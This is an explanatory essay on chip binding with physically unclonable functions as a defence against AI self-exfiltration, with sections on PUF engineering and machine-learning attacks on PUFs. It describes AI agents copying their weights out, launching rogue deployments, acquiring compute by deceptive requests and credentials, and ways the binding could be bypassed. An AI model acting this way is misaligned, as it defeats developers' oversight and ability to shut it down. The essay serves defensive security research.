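# Tying AI models to specific chips: physically unclonable hardware identity as a barrier to self-exfiltration and copying

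## Self-exfiltration and the case for tying a model to its chips

Chip binding, or hardware binding, means storing an AI model in a form that works only on chosen chips. Much of the interest in it is commercial, because companies spend heavily on training models and want stolen copies to be worth little. *Locking Machine Learning Models into Hardware* (Clifford and Saravanan, 2024) has this aim. Chip binding also has a use in AI safety. An AI system that can copy itself onto outside computers could keep running where nobody can switch it off, and chip binding might prevent the copy from running.

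OpenAI proposed a version of this in May 2024. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI prepares its AI safety infrastructure for "advanced AI"*, the company wanted models to stay encrypted until they reach the chip, with only authorised chips able to decrypt them. More ambitious versions add a chip identity that nobody can copy. They use physically unclonable functions (PUFs), which are circuits whose output depends on random variation in manufacturing. They also use secure enclaves, the parts of a processor that keep code and data hidden from the machine's owner, and need remote attestation, in which a chip sends a distant party a signed statement of what it is and what software it loaded.

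### Weights, chips and keys

A trained AI model consists mostly of its weights, a long list of numbers adjusted during training until the model performs well. Pattern Labs and Anthropic's *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025) puts the largest models at hundreds of billions to a few trillion weights. RAND's *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024) estimates that these take up terabytes on disk. Stealing them would spare a thief the expense of training, which, according to the RAND study, was reportedly $78 million for GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. Running a finished model cost an estimated half a cent or less per thousand tokens (a token is a word or part of one). To run a stolen model, a thief with the weights needs only suitable computers and the model's architecture, the plan of how the numbers fit together, which the thief may be able to infer from the weights.

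Models of this size run on accelerators, which are chips built for AI computation and separate from the computer's main processor. Examples include graphics processing units (GPUs) and Google's tensor processing units (TPUs). A large model may occupy many accelerators at once. They combine the weights with the user's input through many multiplications and additions, which require the weights to be unencrypted. Pattern Labs and Anthropic judged methods for computing on encrypted numbers too immature for the scale and speed that AI requires. Readable weights therefore have to exist somewhere whenever the model runs, even if the developer encrypts the file on disk.

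Symmetric encryption uses the same secret key to scramble and unscramble a file, which is unreadable without it. A key is typically only 16 or 32 bytes long but can protect a file of any length, so encryption makes it possible to guard one small secret instead of terabytes of data. This helps only if the key is easier to guard than the file. An upload cap that might stop several terabytes from leaving a data centre would not stop a 32-byte key.

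A digital signature uses a private key and a matching public key. The owner signs a message with the private key, and anyone with the public key can check that the owner signed it and that nobody has altered it since. A certificate is a signed statement that a particular public key belongs to a particular party. Certificates can form a chain, in which a chip maker's root key signs a certificate for a factory's key, and the factory's key signs one for the key inside a single chip. A remote computer then needs to trust only the root key in advance, though it is also exposed to any mistake further down the chain.

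### What self-exfiltration is

Self-exfiltration is an AI system copying its own weights out of its developer's control. The European Union's code for developers of the most capable models, *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025), treats exfiltration by the model and exfiltration by an unauthorised person as the same kind of breach, and asks companies to report one within five days of learning that their model was involved. It also lists self-exfiltration among insider threats, alongside disgruntled employees and industrial spies. That classification seems right, because a model that writes code and runs experiments for its developer already has the accounts, permissions and network access that an outside hacker would first have to obtain.

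Jan Leike, then one of the leaders of OpenAI's alignment research, proposed the rule of thumb that a developer controls a model if it is running on the developer's servers (quoted in *linkpost for jan leike on self exfiltration*). Once it runs on someone else's servers, the developer may still legally own it, but the people who run those servers may not respond or may refuse to help. Leike also thought exfiltration was probably impossible to reverse, because copies and backups are easy to make and hard to find. Most of the case for chip binding rests on this point, because if nobody can recall a copy, the developer can only try to make it useless from the start.

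Theft by people also puts the weights on a machine that the developer does not run. RAND wrote its study about human attackers, from opportunistic criminals to the best-resourced states, and noted that at least one of the most capable models of its time had already leaked irreversibly. Irregular, a security company whose chief executive co-wrote the study, counts 38 distinct routes of attack in its summary, *Securing AI Model Weights*. Theft and self-exfiltration can overlap because, as Leike pointed out, a person inside or outside the company might instruct a model to exfiltrate itself. The difference hardly matters for chip binding, since encrypted weights are equally unreadable whoever copied them. It matters a good deal for judging attacks on the binding, because a spy can carry a chip to a laboratory, while a model would have to find someone to do it.

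A rogue deployment is a model running without authorisation or oversight, whether or not it has escaped. *AI catastrophes and rogue deployments*, the essay that introduced the term, defines it as a deployment in which the developer's safety measures are absent. The model might be running in a thief's data centre, or in the developer's own after being started by an employee, a hacker or the model itself. The essay suggests that twenty lines of simple code could be enough to start an internal deployment. It argues that these deployments may be harder to prevent than exfiltration, since model weights are large and a limit on uploads could expose their removal. Internal deployments are easier to end because the developer knows where the data centre is.

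METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, examined the agents in use inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). It concluded that those agents could plausibly have started small rogue deployments, though not highly robust ones, and it expected robustness to rise substantially within months. Chip binding does nothing to stop a rogue deployment on the developer's own machines, because the chips are genuine, the developer has authorised them, and the weights decrypt as they should.

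Rogue replication means AI agents running, acquiring resources and multiplying on computers outside human control. Rogue replication and self-exfiltration can each occur without the other. A model could copy itself out once and never multiply, and agents could multiply from weights that a developer had published for anyone to download. Not every act of self-replication is rogue replication, either. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) defines self-replication as an agent deploying a complete working copy of itself on other machines without human supervision, and those machines could all belong to the company that made the agent.

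### METR's threat model

*Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention* (2025) reports that in July 2023 METR, then known as ARC Evals, proposed to study whether agents could acquire resources, copy themselves and adapt to new obstacles, a combination it named "autonomous replication and adaptation". In November 2024 METR published a fuller account, *The Rogue Replication Threat Model*, which follows the scenario from the first uncontrolled copy to large-scale harm.

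The sequence starts with proliferation, when a developer publishes the weights of a capable model or somebody steals them, and the model passes beyond any one company's control. Some copies then run with no human in charge, because a person released them on purpose or lost control of them. These agents earn money, legally or otherwise, and spend it on computing power to run more copies. As the population grows, it has to survive attempts to shut it down. A large population that is hard to remove could then do damage on a scale that a handful of agents could not.

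METR found no decisive barrier along this path. It estimated that agents would earn hundreds of millions of dollars a year if they took 5% of the market in business email compromise, a fraud in which criminals pose as a boss or supplier to divert payments. It expected reputable hardware sellers to be wary of such customers, but noted that ordinary consumers own many capable GPUs and that consumer purchases attract little scrutiny. It also thought that agents competent at staying anonymous could spread across many hidden clusters of computers, and that the authorities would struggle to find most of these clusters. METR's authors disagreed about how large such a population of agents would become.

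Much of that disagreement is bound to depend on whether an escaped model could compete. Leike, writing before METR's account, expected it to fall behind its former owner because it would probably lack the chips and research skill to build better models. He thought it more likely to find some niche that paid its cloud bills, quite possibly a criminal one. On this view, the result is chaos and real harm but not necessarily catastrophe. This assumes that the escaped model is a poor AI researcher, which is a weaker assumption in late 2026 than it was when he made it.

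METR gave rogue replication lower priority than other threats in 2024, and there is a reasonable case for that ranking. If the scenario begins with weights that have already spread widely, criminals and hostile governments also have them and can use them against targets of their choosing. Rogue agents would add to that harm, but it is not obvious that they would add most of it. A model able to build a large population of copies by itself would also be dangerous in other ways, and some of those dangers would arise inside the company that made it, well before any escape.

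Anthropic and OpenAI have also given autonomous replication less weight in their safety policies, as *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (Air, Volkov et al., 2026) describes. Anthropic's policy at first listed it as a trigger for the stricter ASL-3 safeguards. The 2024 revision reduced it to a "checkpoint" that did not by itself require those safeguards, and the 2026 version dropped it from the ASL-3 thresholds. OpenAI moved autonomous replication from the capabilities it tracks to those it only researches, so the capability no longer holds up a release.

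In February 2026, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* said that loss of control would require an AI system to combine several capabilities over long periods in the real world, which systems at the time could not do. Experiments in May and an attack by OpenAI's agents on the company Hugging Face in July have since made parts of the scenario less hypothetical. Air and colleagues still see two obstacles for a frontier model acting on its own initiative. It must exfiltrate or recreate its weights, and it must find hardware that can run them. Chip binding is an attempt to ensure that even if the weights are exfiltrated, no outside hardware will run them.

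The alternative is to rely on stopping the agents later, which is difficult. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026) reports that a company can turn off individual servers, but that a strong AI system runs across many machines and has no single off switch. A population spread over other people's computers would be even harder to stop, since no one company could even turn off the servers. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026) adopts a definition of loss of control that covers cases where regaining control is "either extremely costly or impossible", and a mature rogue population would meet either condition.

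### The argument in six premises

Other defences are meant to keep the weights from leaving. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) proposes purpose-built facilities with hardware that lets data flow in only one direction. After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) announced stronger isolation from the internet and wider monitoring. Chip binding is based on the assumption that such defences will sometimes fail.

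The developer stores the weights only in encrypted form. Before a chip can run the model, it must show that it is authorised and has loaded approved software. Only then does it obtain the key, either from a key broker, a service that releases keys to machines that pass this check, or from a secret that never leaves the chip. The chip decrypts the weights inside an enclave, a protected part of its circuitry, and computes with them there. Pattern Labs and Anthropic describe designs of this kind, in which only the accelerator's enclave can access the key. These designs do not need a PUF. Using a PUF as the source of the chip's identity is a proposal to avoid permanently storing a secret that an attacker could read out and copy.

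Weights are better suited to being tied to chips than most secrets are, because they are a file and a developer can decide where that file goes. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) contrasts them with the know-how behind a model, which is scattered across code, documents, conversations and people's heads.

For chip binding to stop rogue replication, six things have to be true.

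1. Nobody can copy a chip's identity. If an attacker can build a second chip, or write a program, that gives the same answers as an authorised chip, then the model is bound to a pattern of answers and will run wherever the attacker can reproduce it.

2. The stored model is useless without that identity. Proposals differ in how much they promise here. Strong encryption would leave an attacker with noise. Clifford and Saravanan aim lower, at making a leaked model inconvenient to use without special hardware or major changes to the model. Inconvenience may be enough to protect a business. It is less reassuring against an adversary that is itself a skilled programmer and has plenty of time.

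3. Decrypted weights and keys never leave a protected boundary. Since the weights must be readable while the model runs, this premise carries most of the load during normal operation. It also has to hold outside normal operation. Pattern Labs and Anthropic note that insecure backups could defeat the whole arrangement, and so could any readable copy left over from training.

4. A distant party can tell a genuine chip from a fake. The key broker never sees the chip. It sees messages, and it has to decide from those alone whether to release the key.

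5. The chip's makers and its enrolment are trustworthy. Enrolment is the first recording of a chip's identity, against which every later check compares it. A dishonest factory could keep a copy of the secrets. A quieter failure is possible at the developer, where somebody with the right permissions, or an AI agent using that person's account, could add an outside chip to the authorised list. Every later check would then pass, and correctly so.

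6. Rogue replication needs these weights on other chips. This premise is about the threat rather than the lock. It fails if agents can multiply using a model that anyone can download, and RAND saw no value in securing particular copies of a model once it is public. It also fails if an escaping system can do without its own weights. Air and colleagues mention distillation, which is training a smaller model to imitate a larger one, and the plain substitution of another model.

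The first five premises together lead to the limited but useful conclusion that the bound model runs only on authorised chips. The sixth connects that conclusion to rogue replication. *Signals in the Noise* (2026) describes a scenario to which the argument applies. An agent inside a laboratory's research systems obtains extra computing power through requests that look legitimate. It then uses compromised credentials to copy its weights to an outside cloud service, and pays for more machines with cryptocurrency earned from bug bounties, the rewards that companies pay for reports of security flaws. If all six premises hold, the copy in the cloud is a few terabytes of unusable data, and the model cannot run on the extra machines. The developer would also have what Axios found missing, a finite list of chips in known places that it could switch off or refuse to supply with keys.

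Chip binding restricts only where the model runs, so it doesn't prevent the agent's first step, which was to take computing power from the laboratory's own authorised chips. The agent could keep working from those chips and sending instructions to outside machines over the network for as long as nobody noticed.

The lock also has to hold on every authorised chip for as long as the model is worth stealing, while an attacker has to extract the readable weights only once. After that the weights are an ordinary file, with no tie to any chip, and Leike's point about recalling copies applies. An attack that takes a month in a well-equipped laboratory and destroys the chip would therefore still defeat the lock if it yields the weights or the key to them. The same attack is far less worrying if the adversary is a model with no physical access and no human accomplice. Published attacks on chips differ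 enormously in the access they need, so proof that a hostile state could break the lock may be weak evidence that an AI system acting alone could.

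## How a physically unclonable function gives a chip its identity

Transistors and wires with identical designs come out of the factory with slightly different electrical properties, and these differences vary randomly from one chip to the next. A physically unclonable function (PUF) converts the differences into bits. It takes an input, called the challenge, and produces an output, called the response, which depends on both the challenge and the manufacturing variations in that particular chip.

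*Silicon Physical Random Functions* (Gassend, Clarke and colleagues, 2002) coined the name. It defined a PUF as a function from challenges to responses that a physical device embodies and can evaluate quickly, but that an attacker finds hard to characterise. This means that someone who has the device for a while, takes a feasible number of measurements and then gives it back should still know almost nothing about its response to a fresh, randomly chosen challenge. "Feasible" has its usual meaning in computer science, which is that the attacker's time and materials may grow as a fixed power of the device's size, but not exponentially.

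Gassend and colleagues adapted the chip version from an optical device called the physical one-way function, a small block of clear epoxy full of tiny glass spheres. A laser shone through the block, a camera recorded the resulting speckled pattern, and software reduced the pattern to 2,400 bits. Each laser angle was a different challenge. The materials cost about a cent, but a forger would have had to place the spheres to within a fraction of a micrometre. Drilling a hole half a millimetre wide changed nearly half the bits. Routine handling of an undamaged block changed about a quarter of them, so noise was a problem from the start.

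Silicon let designers put the random structure and the equipment that measures it on the same chip. Gassend and colleagues loaded the same circuit into several field-programmable gate arrays, which are chips whose circuitry the buyer configures. On each chip, a signal ran continuously around each of eight loops, and a counter recorded the number of laps. The chips were mass-produced and the factory had tuned them to be as alike as possible, but they still differed enough to be identified reliably. Dividing one loop's count by another's removed much of the effect of temperature. The team estimated that ten loops could tell apart up to 10 billion chips. One use it had in mind was a form of chip binding, in which software would run on only one processor so that a pirated copy would fail.

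### What "unclonable" covers

One of the two ways to copy a PUF is to manufacture a second chip with the same responses. Gassend and colleagues considered this hopeless in practice, because a forger would have to make a huge number of chips and measure each one thoroughly to find a match. They called a type of PUF "manufacturer resistant" if nobody, including its maker, can produce two alike.

The other way is to write a program that gives the same responses, a "virtual counterfeit". Gassend and colleagues argued that such a program would have to reproduce the delays inside the chip to within 0.01%. They were less sure here, and thought the most plausible attack was to build a model from observed responses.

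A PUF can safely be called unclonable only in the sense that nobody can manufacture a second chip with the same responses. An attacker may still be able to predict the responses, as machine learning has done for many designs, or read them out of the chip. For chip binding, either attack would be as damaging as a physical copy of the chip. Some PUFs have only one response, so an attacker needs to see it only once.

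### The SRAM PUF

Static random-access memory (SRAM) is the fast memory inside most processors. Each cell stores one bit with two inverters, circuits whose output is the opposite of their input. Each inverter's output feeds the other's input, so the pair has two stable states, which represent 0 and 1.

When an SRAM cell powers on, it has no written value yet, and both of its inverters start to switch at once. *Long-term Continuous Assessment of SRAM PUF and Source of Random Numbers* (Wang, Selimis et al., 2020) traces the result to a pair of transistors, one in each inverter. The transistor that needs the lower voltage to turn on conducts first. Its side of the cell rises and forces the other side down, and the cell settles. Manufacturing differences mean the two transistors are rarely identical, so most cells settle the same way at every power-up. If they were identical, electrical noise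 would decide the outcome each time.

A block of memory therefore starts up in a pattern that is nearly the same each time on one chip and very different on another. This is called a weak PUF because it has a small number of possible outputs, not because its security is poor. The pattern normally stays inside the chip, which uses it to derive a key.

The pattern appears only after the memory has lost power completely. Zeinzinger, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Comparative Analysis of SRAM PUF Temperature Susceptibility on Embedded Systems*, warn that an ordinary reset on many small processors leaves the memory powered and its old contents intact. They also advise overwriting the pattern after use so that programs that run later can't read it.

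### The arbiter PUF

A strong PUF accepts so many challenges that nobody could record all the responses. The standard example is the arbiter PUF, in which two signals start together, one on an upper path and one on a lower path, and race through n stages of the chip. Each stage receives one bit of the challenge. If the bit is +1, the signals stay on their paths, and if it is −1, they swap paths. A small circuit at the end, the arbiter, registers which signal arrived first, and this is the response.

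The formula for the response, as Fei, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Unified Framework for Qualifying Security Boundary of PUFs Against Machine Learning Attacks*, write it, is

r = sign(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ)

- r is the response, +1 or −1, and "sign" means taking only whether the sum is positive or negative.
- wᵢ is the difference between the two delays at stage i. Manufacturing fixes it, and it varies from chip to chip.
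- xᵢ is the product of the challenge bits from stage i to the last stage, cᵢ × cᵢ₊₁ × … × cₙ. It is +1 if the signals swap an even number of times from there on, and −1 if they swap an odd number of times.

The products are necessary because a swap transfers any lead from one path to the other, and a second swap transfers it back. For example, a chip might have three stages with delay differences of 2, −1 and 3 picoseconds. For the challenge (+1, −1, +1), the x values are −1, −1 and +1, so the sum is −2 + 1 + 3 = 2 and the response is +1. Changing the last challenge bit to −1 reverses the sign of all three x values, so the response becomes −1. A second chip with differences of −1, 2 and −2 responds to the original challenge with −1, because its sum is 1 − 2 − 2 = −3.

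With 64 stages there are 2⁶⁴ possible challenges, about 18 billion billion, but only 64 delay differences determine all the responses. The version in *APUF-SNG* (Williams, Moghadam and colleagues, 2026) has 65 values because it adds a constant term for any imbalance between the last stage and the arbiter. Modelling attacks exploit the fact that so few secret values generate so many responses. Gassend and colleagues had already noticed this weakness in a similar circuit of their own, and they added components to complicate the relation between challenge and delay.

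To identify a chip by a strong PUF, its owner records some challenge-response pairs at enrolment and keeps them secret. Later, the owner sends the chip one of the recorded challenges and checks its response against the recorded one. Gassend and colleagues specified that each pair should be used only once, because an eavesdropper may have copied it, and that the chip must be returned to have more pairs recorded when they run out.

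Close races give unreliable responses because noise adds a small random amount to the final time difference. The probability of one response over the other is Φ(Δ/σ), where Δ is the time difference without noise, σ is the typical size of the noise and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If Δ is three times σ, the less likely response appears about once in 700 readings. If Δ is zero, both responses are equally likely. PUF designers usually avoid challenges that produce near-ties, but Williams and colleagues look for them because they want a source of random numbers.

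### Uniqueness, reliability and entropy

Engineers compare two responses by measuring the share of bits that differ. The share that differs between two readings of the same chip is the usual measure of reliability, and it should be close to zero. The share that differs between two chips measures uniqueness, and it should ideally be 50%. A share of 100% would be useless because each chip's response would be the other's with every bit flipped.

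Wang and colleagues ran the longest of the SRAM tests described here. They switched 16 hobbyist circuit boards on and off for two years, about 11 million times each. On average, a reading differed from the chip's reference pattern in 2.49% of bits at the start and 2.97% by the end. Readings from different boards differed in 46.8% of bits throughout. The researchers worked for Intrinsic ID, which sells SRAM PUFs, but independent theory also predicts that readings become less reliable with age, because a transistor that stays on slowly comes to need a higher voltage, which brings the cell closer to balance. Earlier laboratory tests that sped up ageing with heat and high voltage had predicted a steeper decline.

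Temperature had a larger effect than two years of use. Zeinzinger and colleagues tested 14 boards of each of two closely related microcontrollers, using reference patterns taken at 25 °C. The average errors were 3.9% and 4.2% at that temperature, and 5.4% and 7.7% at 50 °C, where the worst single reading reached 11.4%. Cooling to 10 °C also raised the errors, because they depend on the distance from the enrolment temperature. These figures come from cheap microcontrollers and may not carry over to AI accelerators. But a server chip that restarts while still warm may be far from the temperature at which the factory enrolled it, so accelerators would need the same test.

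Entropy measures how hard a response is to guess. Min-entropy, the cautious version, is based only on the attacker's best guess. If the more common value of a bit appears with probability p, its min-entropy is −log₂ p, which is one bit for a fair cell and zero for a cell that always starts up the same way on every chip. Wang and colleagues found 0.65 bits per cell. Most of the shortfall came from bias, because 62.7% of the cells started up as 1, and that alone would lower the figure to 0.67. *DUFT* (2026) reports only 0.41 and 0.45 for two other types of SRAM and attributes these low values to a poor sample of chips. Good scores on these measures are weak evidence that a strong PUF's responses are unpredictable. Fei and colleagues point to designs that machine learning broke soon after they passed the usual statistical tests.

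One SRAM is easy to tell from another because errors affect around 3% of bits, while different chips differ in around 47%. Deriving a key is much harder, because encryption requires every bit of the key to be correct.

### From a noisy reading to a fixed key

The usual solution is a fuzzy extractor, which Dodis, Ostrovsky and colleagues (2008) defined in *Fuzzy Extractors* with fingerprints and other biometric data in mind. Its "Generate" procedure takes the first reading and outputs a key and some helper data. Its "Reproduce" procedure takes a later reading and the helper data, and outputs the same key if the two readings are close enough. The chip can therefore discard the key and the reading, and keep only the helper data. The helper data need not be secret, because the definition requires the key to look random even to someone who has the helper data.

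The code-offset construction is the simplest way to build one. It uses an error-correcting code, a set of bit strings (codewords) so unlike each other that a few wrong bits cannot turn one into another. At enrolment the chip reads its cells, picks a codeword at random, and stores the exclusive-or of the reading and the codeword as helper data. Each bit of the helper data is 0 where the two agree and 1 where they disagree. Later the chip takes a new reading and combines it with the helper data by exclusive-or, which gives the original codeword with an error wherever a cell has flipped. The chip corrects the errors to recover the exact codeword, then combines that with the helper data to recover the exact original reading.

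In the simplest code, every key bit is repeated five times, so the only codewords are 00000 and 11111. Suppose five cells read 10110 at enrolment and the chip picks 1 as the key bit. The helper data is the difference between 10110 and 11111, which is 01001. At the next reading, the third cell flips, giving 10010. Applying 01001 to this gives 11011, which has a majority of 1s, so the chip recovers its key bit of 1.

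More repetition makes failure less likely. The following table is for a 128-bit key, assuming each cell has a 5% chance of flipping, independently of the others.

| Cells per key bit | Cells in total | Chance that a key bit is wrong | Chance that the key is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 128 | 1 in 20 | 99.9% |
| 5 | 640 | 1 in 860 | 14% |
| 15 | 1,920 | 1 in 5.5 million | 0.002% |

With five cells per bit, a key bit is wrong if three or more cells flip. That is rare for any one bit, but all 128 bits must be right, so the key fails about one time in seven. With 15 cells per bit, at least eight must flip, and the key fails about twice in 100,000 attempts. This takes 1,920 cells, which is only 240 bytes of memory.

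These figures are sensitive to the error rate. At 7.7%, the average for the worse of the two microcontrollers at 50 °C, the 15-cell key would fail about 6 times in 10,000, or about 27 times as often as in the figures above. Zeinzinger and colleagues saw the same effect in practice with a different kind of fuzzy extractor and 128-bit readings. Set to tolerate five wrong bits, the extractor worked at 25 °C but failed at 10 and 50 °C, and raising the limit to eight fixed the failures.

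Some cells also flip more often than others. In the two-year test, about 86% of the cells started up the same way in a thousand consecutive readings, so nearly all of the errors came from the rest. The average failure rate over many chips may still be close to the table's, but the failures would be concentrated in a few chips where several unstable cells support the same key bit. A factory can find most of the unstable cells by reading each chip repeatedly at enrolment, and leave them out.

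### What helper data reveals when cells are biased

In the five-cell example, an attacker who sees the helper data 01001 knows that the cells read either 10110, with a key bit of 1, or 01001, with a key bit of 0. If each cell is equally likely to be 0 or 1, the two cases are equally likely and the attacker has learned nothing about the key.

Real cells are often biased. Wang and colleagues measured 62.7% ones, which makes the pattern with three ones about 1.7 times as likely as the pattern with two. Guessing the pattern with more ones would give the right key bit 73% of the time. With 15 cells per bit, that rises to 85%, so the extra repetition that makes the key reliable also makes the leak worse. At 85%, the most likely 128-bit key would have about a one in 2 billion chance of being correct, compared with one in 2¹²⁸, or roughly one in 3 followed by 38 zeros, for a sound key.

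Dodis and colleagues stated that using the codeword's bits directly as the key is safe only if the readings are uniformly random. Their general method recovers the whole original reading and then hashes it down to a shorter key, which concentrates the remaining unpredictability. They also proved that if a code uses n cells to carry k bits, the helper data reduces the reading's entropy by at most n − k bits. Five-fold repetition uses 640 cells to carry 128 bits, so the loss could be as much as 512 bits. If each cell has 0.65 bits of entropy, the 640 cells hold only 416 bits, and the bound does not guarantee that any entropy remains for the key.

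One remedy is a more efficient code. If each cell supplies 0.65 bits of entropy, the code must carry more than 0.35 bits per cell before the proof guarantees any secrecy, and five-fold repetition carries only 0.2. The theoretical limit at a 5% error rate is about 0.7, which leaves room for a suitable code, but not a crude one. Another remedy is to remove the bias from the readings first. Wang and colleagues cite schemes that can handle cells biased as much as 75% to 25%. The leak is therefore mostly a risk of careless design, but it is easy to miss because a leaky key works just as reliably as a secure one.

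### PUF-derived keys and fused keys

Chip makers can more simply store a key in a row of fuses, microscopic links on the chip that the factory can permanently alter to record one bit each. A fused key has no noise to correct and no helper data to leak, so it avoids all the problems described in the last two sections.

A PUF's advantage over a fused key is greatest when the chip is switched off. A fused key is always present, so somebody who steals the chip can open it and look for the key. A key derived from an SRAM PUF exists only while the chip is running, and a switched-off chip contains only the helper data and tiny differences between transistors. For PUFs that rely on circuit delays, Gassend and colleagues added that opening the package and removing layers would probably change the delays. They suggested running PUF wires over other sensitive circuits, so that anyone probing underneath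 would destroy the identity. In 2002 they had not yet tested this on real chips.

A PUF also makes the hardware harder to duplicate. Anyone who knows a fused key can, in principle, write it into a blank chip of the same type, but nobody can write a PUF's start-up pattern into another chip. This advantage is limited because a thief who has the PUF-derived key doesn't need a second chip. Software can use the key directly to send a distant computer the same correct answers.

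Neither method protects the key while it is in use. Once the chip rebuilds a PUF-derived key, ordinary circuits hold it, so it is exposed to the same software flaws and power or timing leaks as a fused key. A dishonest manufacturer can also record a PUF's responses at enrolment, just as it can copy a fused key.

A PUF therefore adds protection mainly against a spy with a laboratory. A fused key that software cannot read works about as well against an AI model acting alone over a network.

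### PUFs in GPUs and AI accelerators

SRAM PUFs are an established commercial technology. Wang and colleagues report that Microsemi and NXP had put them in products by 2020. Those products are mostly small chips designed for security, and there is much less evidence about SRAM PUFs in large processors.

In *Investigating SRAM PUFs in large CPUs and GPUs*, Van Aubel, Bernstein and Niederhagen (2015) checked whether the large amount of SRAM in processors and graphics cards already had start-up patterns that could serve as a PUF, even though nobody had designed it for that purpose. On an AMD processor, they tried to read the registers and cache at ever earlier points in the start-up sequence, and eventually modified the firmware that runs before anything else. They found only zeros and data that the start-up software had written, because the processor clears this memory before any program can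 read it.

On an older graphics card, NVIDIA's GTX 295, by contrast, a short program could copy out nearly all of the fast shared memory, about 490,000 bytes per GPU, before anything had overwritten it. Across 17 GPUs, the patterns in this memory had the properties of a good PUF. In the repeatability measurements, readings differed in about 5% of bits when they came from the same GPU and in 40% to 60% when they came from different GPUs.

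A later version of NVIDIA's driver cleared much of the memory, and the same program recovered nothing from a newer NVIDIA card. It had never worked on cards from ATI, the other large maker. Van Aubel and colleagues suspected that the makers were deliberately closing off access to leftover data in memory, which makes sense because such data can expose one program's secrets to another. An open PUF would also have made a poor identity because, as the team pointed out, an attacker with full control of the computer's software could read the pattern and impersonate the machine. The researchers recommended a built-in function that uses the pattern without releasing it from the chip, but only the chip's maker can add one.

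NVIDIA appears to have taken the simpler route for AI. Its H100, which reached the market in late 2022, was the first AI accelerator with comprehensive support for secure enclaves. According to *Nvidia Hopper H100*, a wiki page from Edgeless Systems, which sells software for such hardware, every H100 has its own private key "burned into the fuses" during production. NVIDIA then issues a certificate for the matching public key.

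That account comes from a third party and covers only the H100, so we can't infer from it what AMD or Google do. It also doesn't fully rule out a PUF in the H100, because a factory can encrypt a key with a PUF-derived key before writing it into the fuses. Still, it shows that an accelerator can prove its identity to a remote computer without relying on random manufacturing variation.

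## Machine-learning attacks on PUFs

The first premise of chip binding, that nobody can copy a chip's identity, fails if a program can predict a PUF's responses. In a modelling attack, an attacker collects challenge-response pairs from a PUF and trains a model on them until it can predict the responses to new challenges. *PUF Modeling Attacks* (Rührmair and Sölter, 2014) calls this the most relevant and effective attack on strong PUFs, which accept a vast number of challenges.

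The attack needs no laboratory, and its product is a small program that anyone who has it can copy without limit.

### Why a strong PUF can be learned

In a 64-stage arbiter PUF, 65 fixed delay values determine every response. Each challenge-response pair gives the attacker the sign of one weighted sum of those values, which rules out every combination of delays that would have produced the opposite sign. After enough pairs, the remaining combinations are so similar that they give the same response to almost every challenge.

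A training program can learn an arbiter PUF a little at a time because nearly correct estimates of its delays predict most responses correctly. Having few hidden values is not enough to make a function learnable. A standard cipher may have a key of only 128 bits, and a few known inputs and outputs contain enough information to determine it. Nobody can find the key from them, however, because a guess with one wrong bit produces output that looks random, so the attacker can't tell that the guess was close.

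The arrangement of a PUF's hidden values matters as much as their number. *Modeling Attacks on Physical Unclonable Functions* (Rührmair, Sehnke and colleagues, 2010) compares a plain arbiter PUF of 2,048 stages with a design that combines eight arbiter PUFs of 256 stages each. Both contain the same amount of randomness, but the second is far harder to model.

For the plain arbiter PUF, they found that the number of pairs an attacker needs is approximately

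N ≈ 0.5 × (k + 1) / ε

where k is the number of stages and ε is the share of predictions that are wrong. For 64 stages and 1% errors, the formula gives 3,250 pairs, and their program actually needed 2,555. Doubling the number of stages only about doubles the number of pairs, so a longer circuit gives little protection.

Challenge-response pairs are usually easy to obtain. In the basic identification scheme, the chip and the verifier exchange them unencrypted, so an eavesdropper can record them. An attacker who can query the PUF directly can collect them much faster, because most electronic strong PUFs run at a few megahertz.

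### The published record

Rührmair and colleagues attacked simulated PUFs. They trained a model on 640 challenge-response pairs in a hundredth of a second, on a desktop computer worth less than €1,000, and it predicted 95% of the responses of a 64-stage arbiter PUF. A real chip reproduces only about 95% of its own responses when its temperature changes by 45 °C. A verifier must tolerate that many errors to accept a genuine chip, so it would also accept the model.

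They also attacked the XOR arbiter PUF, which was introduced in 2007 to resist such attacks. It sends the same challenge to several arbiter PUFs and combines their responses by exclusive-or, so changing any one response flips the final one. This makes training harder, because a good model of one component helps little until the others are roughly right too. Training often got stuck and had to start again. They estimated that, for a given number of challenge-response pairs, the number of restarts grows as (k + 1)ˡ / l!, where k is the number of stages and l is the number of components. With 64 stages, adding a sixth component multiplies the number of restarts by about 11. The team modelled a PUF with six 64-stage components in 31 hours, but reported no success with six 128-stage components.

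*PUF Modeling Attacks on Simulated and Silicon Data* (Rührmair, Sölter and colleagues, 2013) found that attacks on arbiter and XOR arbiter PUFs worked almost as well on real chips as in simulation. The tests used four million responses from real chips, half from configurable chips and half from custom-made ones.

In *The Gap Between Promise and Reality* (2015), Becker broke the security of radio tags sold for access control, payments and the detection of counterfeit medicines. Each tag contained an arbiter PUF and combined four of its responses into one. Four runs of the identification protocol, which took less than 200 milliseconds, gave enough data to model a tag. A smartcard emulator costing less than $25 could then impersonate it.

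Becker's second and more damaging result was that an attacker can model the components of an XOR PUF one at a time. The PUF's responses are noisy, and an attacker can find the unstable ones by repeating challenges. An unstable response shows that at least one component had a close race. With this attack, the number of challenges needed grows linearly with the number of components, rather than exponentially as researchers had believed. Becker concluded that plain XOR PUFs were unusable in practice, whatever their size.

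The interpose PUF, proposed in 2018, was meant to withstand this attack. It consists of two XOR PUFs, and the response of the first becomes an extra challenge bit for the second. *Splitting the Interpose PUF* (Wisiol, Mühl et al., 2020) broke it by modelling the two parts separately. The attacks took from a few seconds to a few days and used realistic numbers of challenge-response pairs.

Attackers have also broken feed-forward PUFs, in which the state of the race at an early stage sets some of the later switches, so the challenge doesn't control every stage. Rührmair and colleagues modelled versions with up to eight feed-forward loops in 2010. Designers proposed a more varied version, the heterogeneous feed-forward PUF, in 2020, and Fei and colleagues say it was broken in 2024.

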